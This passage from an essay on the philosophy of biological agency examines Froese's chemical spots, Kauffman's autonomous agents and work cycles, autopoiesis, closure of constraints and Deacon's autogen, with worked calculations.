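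Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2013), in *Motility at the origin of life*, simulated a system without a bead or a droplet to carry the activity. Two chemicals spread over a flat surface. The first, A, serves as food, and the second, B, turns A into more of itself by the reaction A + 2B → 3B. B also decays. If a and b are their concentrations, then

∂a/∂t = D_A∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D_B∇²b + ab² − kb,

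where the terms with ∇² describe how the chemicals spread, r is the rate at which fresh food arrives and k is the rate at which B decays. For some values of r and k, B gathers into separate spots. It forms near the centre of each spot, spreads outward and decays at the edges. A spot has no membrane, and its material is constantly replaced, as in a flame. Once it exists, it can survive in some conditions in which no spot would have formed.

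If we ignore spreading, B increases wherever ab is greater than k. Suppose that k is 0.09 and that b is 0.3 on both sides of a spot. Where a is 0.32, ab is 0.096 and B increases. Where a is 0.28, ab is 0.084 and B decreases. The spot therefore moves toward food by growing on one side and dying away on the other.

Froese and colleagues used a "virtual pipette" to add or remove chemicals at a chosen point. Adding food attracted a nearby spot, and adding a lot made it divide. Removing chemicals made a spot move away, but if the pipette came too close too quickly, the spot died. Spots also keep away from one another, because each uses up the food around it.

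Moving brings the spot to the food it needs to persist. Because the spot has no sensor separate from its growth, a chemical that resembled food but didn't react wouldn't attract it, although such chemicals attract some bacteria. By Egbert's first test, the spot therefore responds to its own needs. But it can't hold back from growing wherever there is food, even if waiting would help it last longer. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is a by-product of its metabolism, whereas organisms have partly separate mechanisms for regulating what they do. Some theorists call such regulation adaptivity and consider it necessary for agency.

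Where food is uniform, a spot grows equally on all sides and stays where it is. Froese and colleagues found two ways to make it move. In one, B leaves a waste product as it decays, and the waste slows the reaction, multiplying its rate by e^(−wp), where p is the waste's concentration. With w = 0.015, the value they used, the reaction runs at half speed when p reaches about 46. Spots move away from their waste and leave a trail of it. One spot followed a spiral path, became trapped in its own waste and disappeared.

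In the other version, a third chemical feeds on B and forms a tail behind the spot. The spot grows away from the tail, and the tail follows. The tail is a parasite because it uses up B and adds nothing to the reaction that produces B, but the movement it causes can be useful. In a simulation on a surface 2 units wide, Froese and colleagues removed the food from a randomly chosen square, 0.5 units wide, in the right half every 1,000 time units. A spot with a tail travels about 0.4 units in that time. Spots with tails survived in the right half because they reached the cleared areas sooner, but spots without tails crowded them out in the undisturbed left half.

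This comparison shows that movement can help a population of spots persist, but not that it helps any individual spot live longer. The same equations govern both halves of the surface, and a spot with a tail doesn't adjust its movement to the danger around it. It keeps moving on both halves, although movement is useful on the right and harmful on the left.

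## Kauffman's autonomous agents

Froese and colleagues simulated chemical spots that feed, move and divide, much as bacteria do. Stuart Kauffman's definition of an agent would still exclude them, because their chemistry involves only spontaneous reactions. In the chapter *Autonomous Agents* of his book *Investigations* (2000), he defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. In a work cycle, a spontaneous process drives a non-spontaneous one, and the machinery then returns to its starting state so that the cycle can repeat.

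A swimming bacterium meets both conditions. In *E. coli*, protons flow spontaneously into the cell through the motor, which turns the flagellum. They would not flow back out on their own, so the cell uses energy from its food to pump them out, which lets the motor keep turning. The cell also eventually divides.

Kauffman didn't derive the definition from anything more basic. He writes that he struggled for weeks to find a promising set of properties, then jumped to this one. He suspects that it also defines life, but doesn't insist on it. In *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) writes that the definition is true of all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases", which he doesn't list.

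### An engine with a handle

Kauffman explains work cycles with an idealised engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in the nineteenth century. A cylinder of gas with a piston sits between a hot body at temperature T₁ and a cold one at T₂. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) adds a handle so that someone can slide the cylinder back and forth.

At the start the gas is compressed and hot. The operator slides the cylinder against the hot body and lets the gas push the piston out, while heat from the hot body keeps the gas from cooling. Halfway through the stroke, the operator moves the cylinder to the middle, where it touches neither body. The gas goes on expanding and cools to T₂. The operator then slides the cylinder against the cold body and pushes the piston back in. Compression would normally warm the gas, but the cold body draws off the heat. Finally, the operator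 returns the cylinder to the middle and pushes the piston the rest of the way in, which heats the gas to T₁ again.

The engine yields work because a cool gas takes less effort to compress than a hot gas gives back when it expands. If the operator simply retraced the first two steps, compression would use up everything that expansion had supplied. An ideal engine that takes in heat Q from the hot body delivers

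W = Q(1 − T₂/T₁)

in each cycle. With 1,000 joules of heat, a hot body at 500 kelvin and a cold one at 300, that is 400 joules of work. The other 600 joules go into the cold body.

The hot and cold bodies supply the energy, but they don't determine the order of the steps. In the reverse order, the same cylinder works as a refrigerator, which uses work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. Something therefore has to organise the strokes. In a real engine, gears and rods do this, and they return to their starting positions, so the engine can repeat the cycle. Kauffman contrasts this with a cannon whose ball knocks over a steel beam, which hits a lever and tosses another ball into the air. Energy passes through the whole device, which can't run again until someone reloads the cannon and stands the beam back up.

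He concludes that science has concepts of matter, energy, entropy and information but no theory of organisation. Kauffman wants to know how the equivalent of gears could come to exist in a system that nobody designed. Engineers understand the timing of an engine well, but their knowledge doesn't explain this because they start with a purpose and a workshop.

### A molecular agent on paper

Kauffman's chemical example combines a self-copying molecule with a chemical engine. The molecule is a hexamer, a strand of DNA six units long. Units C and G pair with each other, and paired strands run in opposite directions. A strand with the sequence CCGCGG therefore pairs with one that, read in its own direction, is also CCGCGG. If the hexamer binds two three-unit pieces, the trimers CCG and CGG, it holds them end to end until they join to form another copy of the hexamer.

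Left alone, this reaction runs only until hexamers break up as fast as they form. To push it further, Kauffman couples it to the breakdown of pyrophosphate, a molecule made of two linked phosphates, which releases free energy when it splits. We can calculate how much difference this could make. At equilibrium, the concentration of hexamer divided by the product of the two trimer concentrations has a fixed value. If every joining splits one pyrophosphate, the coupling multiplies that value by

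e^(ΔG/RT),

where ΔG is the free energy released per mole of pyrophosphate, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant, about 8.3 joules per mole per kelvin. For 10,000 joules per mole at 300 kelvin, the factor is about 55. This is what Kauffman means by "excess" copying.

The engine then has to be reset. An electron absorbs light and releases energy as it falls back to its original state. This energy links two phosphates into pyrophosphate again, and one of the trimers catalyzes this step.

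Two feedbacks take the place of the handle. Free phosphate makes the hexamer a better catalyst, and pyrophosphate blocks the catalyst that resynthesizes it. When pyrophosphate is plentiful, its resynthesis is switched off and copying starts slowly. Copying uses up pyrophosphate and releases phosphate, which speeds up further copying. Once pyrophosphate is scarce, the catalyst is no longer blocked, and light drives the resynthesis. If everything ran in reverse, the hexamers would split into trimers and the system would give off light, which Kauffman says would make it a flashlight instead of an agent.

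He and his colleagues simulated this system in a well-stirred container, with a steady supply of trimers and light and continual removal of hexamers. Kauffman writes in *Autonomous Agents*, a report to NASA with the same title as the chapter, that the system made hexamers faster than a mixture of hexamers and trimers alone, so natural selection would favour it. For some values of the model's thirteen constants, which are mostly reaction rates, the concentrations also rose and fell in a regular cycle.

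The comparison is a weak test because the plain mixture gets no energy from light, and an extra source of energy would be expected to make a difference. A more informative test would give two systems the same light and remove the feedbacks from one of them, since Kauffman's argument is about how processes are organised. The regular cycle also appears only for some parameter values. For others, copying and resynthesis can happen at the same time and at a constant rate instead of alternating. Kauffman still counts this as a work cycle because phosphate keeps circulating from one form to the other. That is reasonable, but it makes the condition easier to meet than the example of the four-step engine suggests.

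Chemists have built parts of the system. Günter von Kiedrowski made a self-copying DNA hexamer in 1986, and Reza Ghadiri later made a chain of 32 amino acids that copies itself by joining a piece of 15 to a piece of 17. Kauffman doesn't count either as an agent, because both reactions only run down toward equilibrium. Chemists had also built molecular motors, but in 2003 Kauffman wrote that nobody had combined a motor with a self-copying molecule. He expected someone to do so within 10 to 20 years. By the end of that period in 2023, apparently nobody had built a system from scratch that chemists generally accept as a complete example. The simulation also doesn't account for the ingredients drifting apart in open water. Kauffman suggests holding them on a clay surface or inside a droplet-like shell of lipids. To reproduce itself fully, the system would have to make those lipids and share out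 its contents whenever the shell divided.

### Work that builds constraints

Kauffman holds that work is the constrained release of energy. Getting work therefore requires constraints, which someone has usually had to do work to make. In an ordinary engine, for example, the constraints include gears made in a factory.

The next chapter of *Investigations*, *Propagating Organization*, illustrates this with another cannon. A ball fired at the ground makes a hole and some warm dirt. If the ball hits a paddle wheel instead, it can wind a rope that lifts a bucket from a well and tips the water into a pipe leading to a bean field. The explosion is the same in both cases, but different constraints produce different results. Kauffman then lets the ball bounce off the wheel and plough a groove in the soil, so that the water runs along the groove instead of the pipe. The cannon's energy has now built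 a constraint, the groove, that directs a later release of energy.

Cells do this all the time. A cell spends energy to make lipids, which assemble into a membrane. Suppose that two small molecules, A and B, can react in three ways, producing either C and D, E alone, or F and G. Each reaction has an energy barrier that the molecules must cross. When A and B dissolve in the membrane, they move and vibrate differently, which raises some barriers and lowers others. The cell also does work to build an enzyme that lowers the barrier to C and D. D may then attach to a channel in the membrane and open it, which lets ions into the cell and sets off further work.

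A barrier is a strong constraint because reaction rates depend exponentially on its height. Lowering a barrier by ΔE speeds up the reaction by a factor of e^(ΔE/RT), so at 300 kelvin a reduction of 20,000 joules per mole makes it about 3,000 times faster. If the three reactions started out equally fast, more than 99.9% of the A and B would now turn into C and D. The enzyme therefore directs nearly all of the energy into this reaction without adding any.

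Kauffman allows that some constraints form without work. Once a cell has made its lipids, they form a membrane by themselves, because that is their state of lowest energy. He needs this exception because if every constraint required earlier work and all work required earlier constraints, neither could have started.

The cannon's groove does nothing to make another cannon, but the work in a cell eventually builds new copies of the membrane, the enzymes and everything else that directed it, until there are two cells. Kauffman calls this the closure of a set of work tasks. He distinguishes it from catalytic closure, in which every reaction that needs a catalyst finds one within the system. For example, a molecule A might join the two halves of B while B joins the two halves of A, so that the two reactions together sustain themselves, though neither does alone.

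Kauffman's DNA system is far less complete than a cell. It copies one of its catalysts, the hexamer, but the other, a trimer, is supplied from outside as food. The system makes neither the phosphate nor the container. It depends on an experimenter for most of its constraints, yet it satisfies his 2000 definition of an autonomous agent. Later theories of closure of constraints require a system's constraints to maintain one another, whether or not the system reproduces.

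### Food and poison

Kauffman also asks how an agent finds the energy it uses. He imagines a box with two chambers, one hotter than the other, and a small windmill beside a valve between them. When the valve opens, gas rushes through, the windmill's vane turns it to face the wind, and the blades spin. The windmill has detected a source of energy, responded suitably and obtained work from it. Most other ways of examining the box would have been useless. A photograph showing the exact position of every molecule, for instance, wouldn't reveal which chamber was hotter, because that depends on how fast the molecules are moving.

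People chose the vane for the windmill, but organisms got their detectors through mutation and natural selection, which preserved those that happened to pick up something useful. In the following chapter, *A Physics of Semantics?*, Kauffman uses this to explain how a molecule can mean something to a bacterium. The molecule may be food or poison, which he calls "yum" or "yuck", and he judges this by Darwin's criteria. If it is yum, there will probably be more bacteria of this type.

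By 2006, Kauffman and a co-author had listed five conditions that they considered necessary, and probably jointly sufficient, for describing a living thing as an agent. It must reproduce by catalysing its own production, carry out work cycles, have a boundary that marks it off as an individual, and do work that builds constraints and so makes further work possible. It must also make choices and act in ways that have evolved as responses to food or poison.

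This last condition allows for mistakes, such as a bacterium swimming toward a chemical it can't digest. Under the 2000 definition, there is no reason to call this an error, because the bacterium's work cycles run just as well as before. But if the swimming evolved because it led to food, it has failed to do what it evolved to do. The requirements of a boundary and choice also rule out the stirred container of DNA, which has neither.

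But the word "evolved" makes agency depend on history. If chemists could assemble a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would swim toward sugar exactly as the natural cell it was copied from does, yet its response would not have evolved. We could say that the copy isn't an agent, say that it inherits the original's history, or drop the history and ask only whether the response helps the bacterium now. The difficulty affects Kauffman's own forecast, because a system that chemists built from scratch would not qualify as an agent until its descendants had gone through some natural selection.

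The reproduction condition also changes what makes something good for an agent. Food is good for the bacterium because it helps it leave more descendants, and the work cycle has little to do with it. For a bacterium the distinction hardly matters, since what keeps it alive usually helps it divide. A Pacific salmon, however, stops eating on its way upstream, spawns and dies. The journey is good by Darwin's criteria, but it is a strange example of acting on one's own behalf.

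### From one agent to many molecules

Kauffman's later work emphasizes closure more. In *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, Kauffman and Roli (2024) define living organisms as "Kantian wholes" that achieve catalytic, constraint and spatial closure. The name refers to Kant's view that the parts of an organism exist for the sake of the whole and by means of it. They also argue that we should expect molecules that can reproduce as a set to appear once chemistry becomes diverse enough.

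A simple calculation shows why one might think so. A chain of nine units can form in eight ways, because two shorter pieces could have joined at any of eight places. Longer chains can form in more ways, so the number of reactions grows faster than the number of chains. With two kinds of unit, there are 1,022 possible chains of up to nine units and 7,172 ways of joining pieces to make them. With up to 19 units, there are about 1.05 million chains and 17.8 million ways to make them.

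Suppose that each chain has a one-in-a-million chance of catalysing any given joining. In the smaller mixture, a chain has on average about 0.007 catalysed ways of forming, so almost nothing gets made. In the larger mixture, it has about 18, so nearly every chain has a catalyst somewhere in the mixture. The mixture can then reproduce as a whole even if no molecule in it copies itself.

The conclusion depends heavily on the one-in-a-million chance staying the same as the chains get longer. It also assumes that all million kinds of chain are present in useful amounts. In a real pond, most of them would be extremely dilute, and many of the catalysts would also speed up side reactions that use up the ingredients. The argument makes self-sustaining sets more plausible, but it doesn't show how likely they were on the early Earth.

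*Investigations* treats a set of molecules that catalyse one another's formation as only half of an agent, because it may have no work cycle. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, by contrast, describes a form of closure in which three constraints channel three processes that rebuild the same three constraints. It claims that these sets of molecules achieve this closure, and that systems with this closure carry out work cycles and are therefore autonomous agents. If so, every such set is an agent. But in 2000 Kauffman explicitly ruled out von Kiedrowski's pair of DNA hexamers, which catalyse each other's formation, because the pair performs no work cycle.

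One way to reconcile the two positions is to say that the meaning of "work cycle" has changed. In the engine, one process has to drive another that would not happen by itself. In the later account, it may be enough that a release of energy rebuilds whatever channelled it. This requirement is much weaker, and it is no longer clear why a candle flame would not meet it.

### The mule and the hurricane

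The flame narrowly fails the original definition. It reproduces in a loose sense when one candle lights another, but the new flame takes its size and colour from its own wick and wax and inherits nothing from the old one. The flame's heat also keeps it supplied with fuel, but the wax burns and drifts away as gas, and nothing in the process restores it.

A hurricane more plausibly performs a work cycle. In an idealised description, its air takes up heat from the sea at about 300 kelvin, loses heat high in the atmosphere at about 200 kelvin, and sinks again. By Carnot's formula, such an engine could convert up to a third of the heat it absorbs into work, which appears as wind. A hurricane fails Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent only because it doesn't reproduce.

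A mule's muscles and cells constantly carry out work cycles, but the mule isn't an autonomous agent under Kauffman's definition because it is almost always sterile. The definition excludes the hurricane for the same reason, so dropping the requirement to reproduce in order to include the mule would also include the hurricane.

Single cells raise the same problem. A neutrophil, a kind of white blood cell, crawls after bacteria by following the chemicals they give off, then engulfs them. This is at least as good an example of pursuit as a bacterium swimming toward sugar, but a mature neutrophil no longer divides. Similarly, a bacterium given a drug that stopped it from dividing but left its receptors and motors intact would still swim toward sugar. If it was going to get food before the drug, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be afterward.

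Kauffman could point out that most of a mule's tissues contain cells that divide. His 1996 lectures already allowed for agents made up of agents. But when a mule shies away from a snake, the whole animal moves, and its skin cells' ability to divide doesn't help explain that. Putting agents together also isn't enough to make a larger agent. A jar of bacteria contains many agents, but nobody would call its contents as a whole an agent.

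He could also say that a mule belongs to a kind that normally reproduces, as a blind cat belongs to a kind that normally sees. This works if the kind is mammals but not if it is mules, and nothing in the definition determines which to use.

### Why reproduction should matter

There is a good evolutionary reason to think an agent must have ancestors that reproduced. Only things that reproduce, with some variation, can evolve by natural selection, and it's hard to imagine how anything as intricate as a bacterium's steering could have arisen otherwise. But this reason concerns how agents come to exist, so it doesn't require that the agent itself can reproduce. A mule meets the requirement because its ancestors reproduced.

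Reproduction might instead supply the standard of success, as it does in Kauffman's account of food and poison. On that view nothing could be "yum" for a mule, because eating hay won't help it reproduce. That seems plainly wrong, since hay is good for a mule in much the way it is good for a horse. A theory of what is good for an animal should account for this.

A more promising reply is that reproduction matters as strong evidence that a system can construct itself, since building a complete second set of its own constraints shows that it can build them all. But a mule can also construct itself. It grew from a single cell and has replaced most of its material many times since. On this reading, the requirement should be self-construction, and reproduction is one way to demonstrate it. This would exclude the hurricane only if we could also show that a storm doesn't construct itself in the relevant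 sense.

Barandiaran traces the most basic agents to a protocell, a simple forerunner of the cell, and the interactions with its surroundings that keep it alive. His account does not require the protocell to divide. Kauffman may have included reproduction in his definition of an agent because he hoped to define life at the same time. Reproduction is easier to defend in a definition of life, since a world of cells that never multiplied would not have lasted long, but that is no reason to include it in a definition of agency.

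### Is the bacterium's good assumed?

Kauffman answers such complaints by saying that definitions are neither true nor false, only useful or useless. He also admits that his own is circular. He began by saying that a bacterium acts on its own behalf, asked what a system must be to do that, and framed the definition to fit. He therefore can't claim to have discovered that autonomous agents have purposes. He compares the circularity to that of Newton's F = ma, which, according to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, defines force and mass in terms of each other.

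Newton's circle is useful because, together with laws such as that of gravity, it predicts where planets will be. Kauffman's chief evidence that his own definition is useful is that it has led him to new questions. It may well be useful to a chemist who wants to design a new type of reaction network. But a definition is neither true nor false only if it does no more than introduce a new term. Kauffman uses his to answer a question we already understood, which is what it takes for a physical system to act on its own behalf. His answer can therefore be wrong, and the mule is a reason to think it is.

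The circle matters most for value. David Hume argued that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is. In 2003, Kauffman wrote that his definition "jumps this gap definitionally", because once we admit that an agent acts on its own behalf, there is value in a world of facts. He had been more cautious in the book three years earlier, where he thought that autonomous agents bring the beginnings of value but don't overcome Hume's argument.

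The earlier position is better. Kauffman argues that a bacterium reproduces and carries out work cycles, that whatever does these things acts on its own behalf, and that some things are therefore good or bad for the bacterium. If "acts on its own behalf" is only a name for reproducing and carrying out work cycles, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the name adds nothing to the facts. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, the conclusion does follow, but the second premise is then a claim about value and needs its own support. Either way, Kauffman doesn't derive what is good for the bacterium from its physics.

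Kauffman asks whether the jump is legitimate. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he suggests that the definition gives the minimum physical conditions under which it is natural to talk of doing, acting and value. This claim is more modest because it concerns how we talk, and we can check it. People naturally talk about what a mule is trying to do, so reproduction isn't necessary for such talk. Hardly anyone would say that a stirred flask of DNA and phosphate is trying to do anything, so reproduction and a work cycle aren't sufficient. The five conditions handle the flask better, but they still exclude the mule.

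Even when the definition identifies the right systems, it doesn't identify which of their movements are actions. While a bacterium swims, its molecules also vibrate, collide and drift. Kauffman spent a summer with a mathematician, Daniel Yamins, trying to separate what an agent does from what merely happens in and around it, and reports that they found no clean mathematical way to do so. Counting only movements powered by a work cycle as actions would include swimming and exclude drifting with the current, but it would also include the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease.

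## Systems that produce their own constraints

Mules are usually sterile but still build and maintain themselves, which suggests that self-construction is a better mark of an agent than reproduction. But a hurricane also keeps itself going, so we need to know what a mule builds that a storm doesn't. The usual answer, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that an organism makes the parts that build it. Several theorists have tried to state this precisely enough to exclude storms and flames.

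### Parts that produce one another

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree, which produces other trees of its kind, grows by turning nutrients into its own sort of matter, and has leaves and roots that depend on each other. In a watch, one wheel turns another but doesn't make it. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, explain that this gave Kant three classes of things: physical systems with no purpose, artefacts whose purpose comes from a maker or user, and organisms, whose purpose is their own. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* reports that present-day theorists often cite his description of an "organised and self-organising being".

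Kant's criterion is loose, because organisms aren't the only things whose parts produce one another. In the water cycle, which Mossio and Bich discuss, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and evaporation from the lakes produces new clouds. A candle flame is similar, since its heat produces vapour and the burning vapour produces heat.

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. They took the cell as the smallest example. A bacterium's enzymes turn nutrients into lipids, and the lipids form a membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their ingredients together, so the reactions continue, and some of them make new enzymes. The cell has to keep making enzymes because, as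 Bich points out in *Biological Organization*, proteins break down by themselves and can lose their working shape when the temperature or acidity changes.

A flame isn't autopoietic, because it makes neither a boundary nor a wick. A harder case is a set of chemicals in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. Maturana and Varela denied that such a set is autopoietic, because a container that the reactions didn't make determines where they take place. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, finds this somewhat arbitrary. Varela held that being alive depends on a system's processes and not its materials, and a boundary looks like just another material. But the requirement is that the reactions make the boundary, whatever it consists of. Reactions in a flask rely on a container they can't replace, and they soon stop if it breaks.

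### Do autopoietic systems have purposes?

Maturana and Varela at first denied that self-producing systems have purposes. They thought an account of how a system works should mention only its components and their effects on one another. Purposes "belong to the domain of descriptions", in a phrase García-Valdecasas quotes, meaning that an observer adds them when relating the system to something wider. According to Mossio and Bich, the two were arguing against the idea that genes are a program that directs the cell, and against appeals to evolutionary history, which concerns lineages and not the working of an individual organism.

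Maturana and Varela's denial of purpose fits badly with their claim that an autopoietic system subordinates all changes to the maintenance of its own organisation. "Subordinate" suggests that the changes happen for the sake of the organisation. They could have said that the organisation stays the same through every change until the system breaks down. That removes the purpose, but it is true of anything that lasts, including a boulder. They could therefore avoid contradicting themselves only by weakening the claim that made the theory interesting.

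Varela later changed his mind. In an article published after his death, Weber and Varela (2002) wrote that living things have "intrinsic teleology", or purposes of their own. They drew on Hans Jonas, the philosopher who had matched Spinoza's physics to features of life, and argued that our concept of a cause derives from the purposiveness of living things. García-Valdecasas reports that the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo welcomed the return of purpose but thought it broke with the original theory. In Di Paolo's view, an account of purpose should start from purely descriptive terms and arrive at purposes by argument. This criticism is fair, because Varela didn't base his change of mind on any new fact about how cells produce themselves.

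Rod Swenson, who defends autocatakinetic systems, rejected autopoiesis for different reasons in *Autocatakinetics, Yes—Autopoiesis, No* (1992). According to the introduction to a later reprint, he objected to its account of knowledge, thought it made too much of closure, and criticised it for neglecting thermodynamics. For example, a diagram in which A makes B, B makes C and C makes A doesn't show what drives the reactions. Without a supply of energy they would run down, even though the loop is closed.

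Defenders of autopoiesis can answer that Maturana and Varela explicitly said a closed system still has to interact with its environment. They built on the psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between the flow of energy and matter through a living system and the closed loop of dependence among its parts. But Mossio and Bich, who work in the same tradition, concede that the theory never explained how the flow and the loop fit together. So Swenson was right about the omission, even though nothing in autopoiesis conflicts with thermodynamics.

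### Constraints, dependence and closure

In 1991, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished what a process uses up from what makes it happen. When an enzyme helps to turn A into B, A is the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it produces all its own efficient causes. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, agree with the general idea but find it too abstract, because biologists can't use it to identify which things in a cell are efficient causes. They use constraints instead of efficient causes, and combine Rosen's idea with Kauffman's idea that work can build the constraints that direct further work.

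Their definition of a constraint refers to a period of time. Take a process in which A becomes B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process at the time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

- over the period τ, what happens to B is different under C's influence from what would have happened without it;
- the features of C that make this difference are the same after the process as before it.

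An enzyme meets both conditions because it speeds up a reaction and is unchanged when the reaction is over. It does change on a shorter time scale, as it binds to the molecules it acts on, and on a longer one, as it breaks down. So something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and period. Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen because they carry it close to every cell and keep their shape as they do, though the body rebuilds them over months or years.

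Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart's structure is a constraint, although the heart seems to be a counterexample because it gives energy to the blood rather than merely channeling something. In their account, the energy comes from chemicals in the heart's muscle cells, and each beat uses up some of those chemicals. The heart's structure turns that chemical energy into a push in one direction and is still there for the next beat.

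In organisms, constraints maintain one another, whereas a ball rolling down a slope does nothing to maintain the slope that constrains it. A constraint C₁ depends on a constraint C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces the features C₁ needs for its role, with each acting as a constraint at its own time scale. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembled it from amino acids. The dependence is direct if at least one of the features C₁ needs requires no further process after the one C₂ constrains.

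A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another and has another that depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that a strictly closed set can't be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, two unconnected bacteria would count as one system.

### Three constraints in a bacterium

A bacterium contains thousands of constraints, but three are enough to show how a closed set works: a ribosome, a lipid-making enzyme in the membrane, and the membrane itself. In the diagram, each arrow means "helps to produce".

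ribosome → enzyme → membrane → ribosome

A ribosome joins amino acids into an enzyme. The enzyme makes lipids that become part of the cell membrane. The membrane keeps the ribosome's parts close enough together to assemble; in open water, they would drift away. Each of the three is unchanged by the process it channels.

Each dependence is also direct. The number of copies of the enzyme depends directly on the ribosome, although the enzyme's shape depends on it only indirectly, because a newly made enzyme still has to fold. The enzyme sits in the membrane, so the lipids are in place as soon as it makes them. The membrane holds the parts of the ribosome together while they assemble, which is the last step in producing a ribosome.

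The times in the table are rough values for a fast-growing bacterium. The last column gives the time scale of the process that renews each constraint.

| Constraint | What it channels | Acts over | Renewed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | ingredients into lipids | 0.1 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Ribosome | amino acids into the enzyme | 20 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Membrane | loose parts into a ribosome | 120 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

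If we subtract the last column from the one before it, we get −19.9, −100 and +119.9. These add up to zero, as they must in any simple loop, because both columns contain the same times. So unless all the times are equal, at least one constraint has to act over a longer period than the process that renews it. Here that constraint is the membrane. The enzyme makes a lipid in a fraction of a second, but the membrane has to hold for minutes, so it needs a steady supply of lipids. Montévil and Mossio conclude that closure always involves both fast and slow processes, and that we can't observe it at a single moment.

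Even with closure, the bacterium depends on its surroundings. In a test tube, the glass keeps the bacterium's food within reach, but the bacterium does nothing to maintain the glass, so the glass is outside the closed set. The three constraints also depend on many others, so they aren't a system of their own. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest closed set we know of, which here is the cell.

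### How flames and storms fall short

The water cycle isn't closed in this sense. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, so none of them stays unchanged while it acts on the next. The slope of the ground does constrain the water, but the cycle doesn't produce the slope. A river may deepen its bed, but Mossio and Bich point out that the cycle would continue even if rivers didn't do this.

They think that flames and hurricanes lack closure for a related reason. Each produces at most one constraint, its own overall pattern of flow. A hurricane's rotating winds draw moist air toward the centre, which keeps the winds going. But the hurricane doesn't produce the warm sea, the cold upper air or the Earth's rotation, and a candle flame doesn't produce its wick, wax or oxygen. These outside conditions largely determine what the storm or the flame does. Such systems are also simple enough,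 unlike cells, to form by themselves when conditions are right.

Some theorists deny that a flame produces even one constraint. They say that outside conditions fully determine its behaviour and that the pattern exists only for an observer. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whom Mossio and Bich quote, replies that a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises its fuel and draws in fresh air. Bickhard's argument is stronger, since a flame that can't heat its wax goes out even though the wick, the wax and the air are still there. Mossio and Bich leave the question open, but accept that if such systems do constrain themselves, they have purposes of a minimal kind. So closure separates organisms from flames, but it may not separate things that have purposes from things that don't.

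How sharp the line is depends partly on how closely we examine the system. A candle flame draws air upward, which cools the candle's rim and leaves a cup of solid wax around the melted pool. The cup keeps the liquid near the wick, the wick feeds the flame, and the flame keeps the air rising. The air current and the cup therefore look like two constraints that maintain each other. They fail the definition only because the current depends on the cup indirectly, since the wax must first climb the wick, evaporate and burn. Montévil and Mossio give no theoretical justification in their paper for requiring direct dependence, though they think it reflects how tightly organisms are integrated.

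The definition also seems to cover some things that are nothing like organisms, such as a stick in a stream that creates an eddy and is pinned to a rock by it. The eddy depends directly on the stick, and the stick depends directly on the eddy for its position, which lets it divert the water. Neither is used up. These two constraints therefore appear to form a closed set. The definition requires only that the eddy maintain the features relevant to the stick's role, so the eddy doesn't have to produce the wood.

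The same goes for von Kiedrowski's two DNA hexamers, which catalyse each other's formation. Mossio and Bich say they know of no clear example of closure in non-living chemistry apart from theoretical models, and that any real example would be complex enough to be close to living. But their definition sets no minimum level of complexity. They could require a closed set to produce most of what it depends on, which would exclude the stick and the hexamers, but closure would then be a matter of degree.

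In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) now thinks that closure of constraints is too narrow a basis for purpose, because it concerns only how a system makes its parts. He instead bases purpose on an organism's control of its own activity, which is close to what others call adaptivity.

### The autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon starts from lifeless chemistry instead of the cell. He looks for the simplest combination of ordinary processes that would maintain a state of its own. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) begins by distinguishing two ways a process can have an end.

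A terminal process runs until it can go no further, and outside conditions determine where it stops. A dropped stone falls until it hits the ground, and frozen food warms until it reaches room temperature. A target-directed process, such as lifting a box onto a shelf or putting on a coat to stay warm, takes work to produce or hold a state that would not have come about by itself. Conditions inside the system determine which state that is. The work doesn't have to oppose the spontaneous change. Stirring tea, for example, only makes the sugar dissolve sooner.

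In this terminology, whirlpools and flames are terminal because they run down the energy difference that sustains them. Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that living things must rely on terminal processes but keep them from running to completion. They propose joining two such processes so that each provides what the other needs and stops the other before it runs to completion. They call this an autogen. It resembles a virus, which consists of genetic material inside a protein shell, but doesn't need a host cell to copy it. Nobody has made an autogen, though Deacon and García-Valdecasas think it could be made from the kinds of processes that occur in living things.

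In the first process, two catalysts each speed up the formation of the other from ingredients in the surrounding water. A simple equation, which is not theirs, shows why this comes to an end. If the two catalysts behave alike and each has the concentration a, then

da/dt = (ks − d)a,

where s is the concentration of the ingredients, k measures how well the catalysts work, and d is the rate at which they drift away. With k = 0.1, d = 0.2 and s = 10, the catalysts at first increase by 80% per unit of time. But as they multiply they use up the ingredients. When s has fallen to 2, production only just replaces what drifts away, and below that level the catalysts thin out and disappear.

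In the second process, molecules fit together into a closed shell, much as a crystal grows. The growth also stops by itself, because the shell uses up the loose molecules around it until too few are left.

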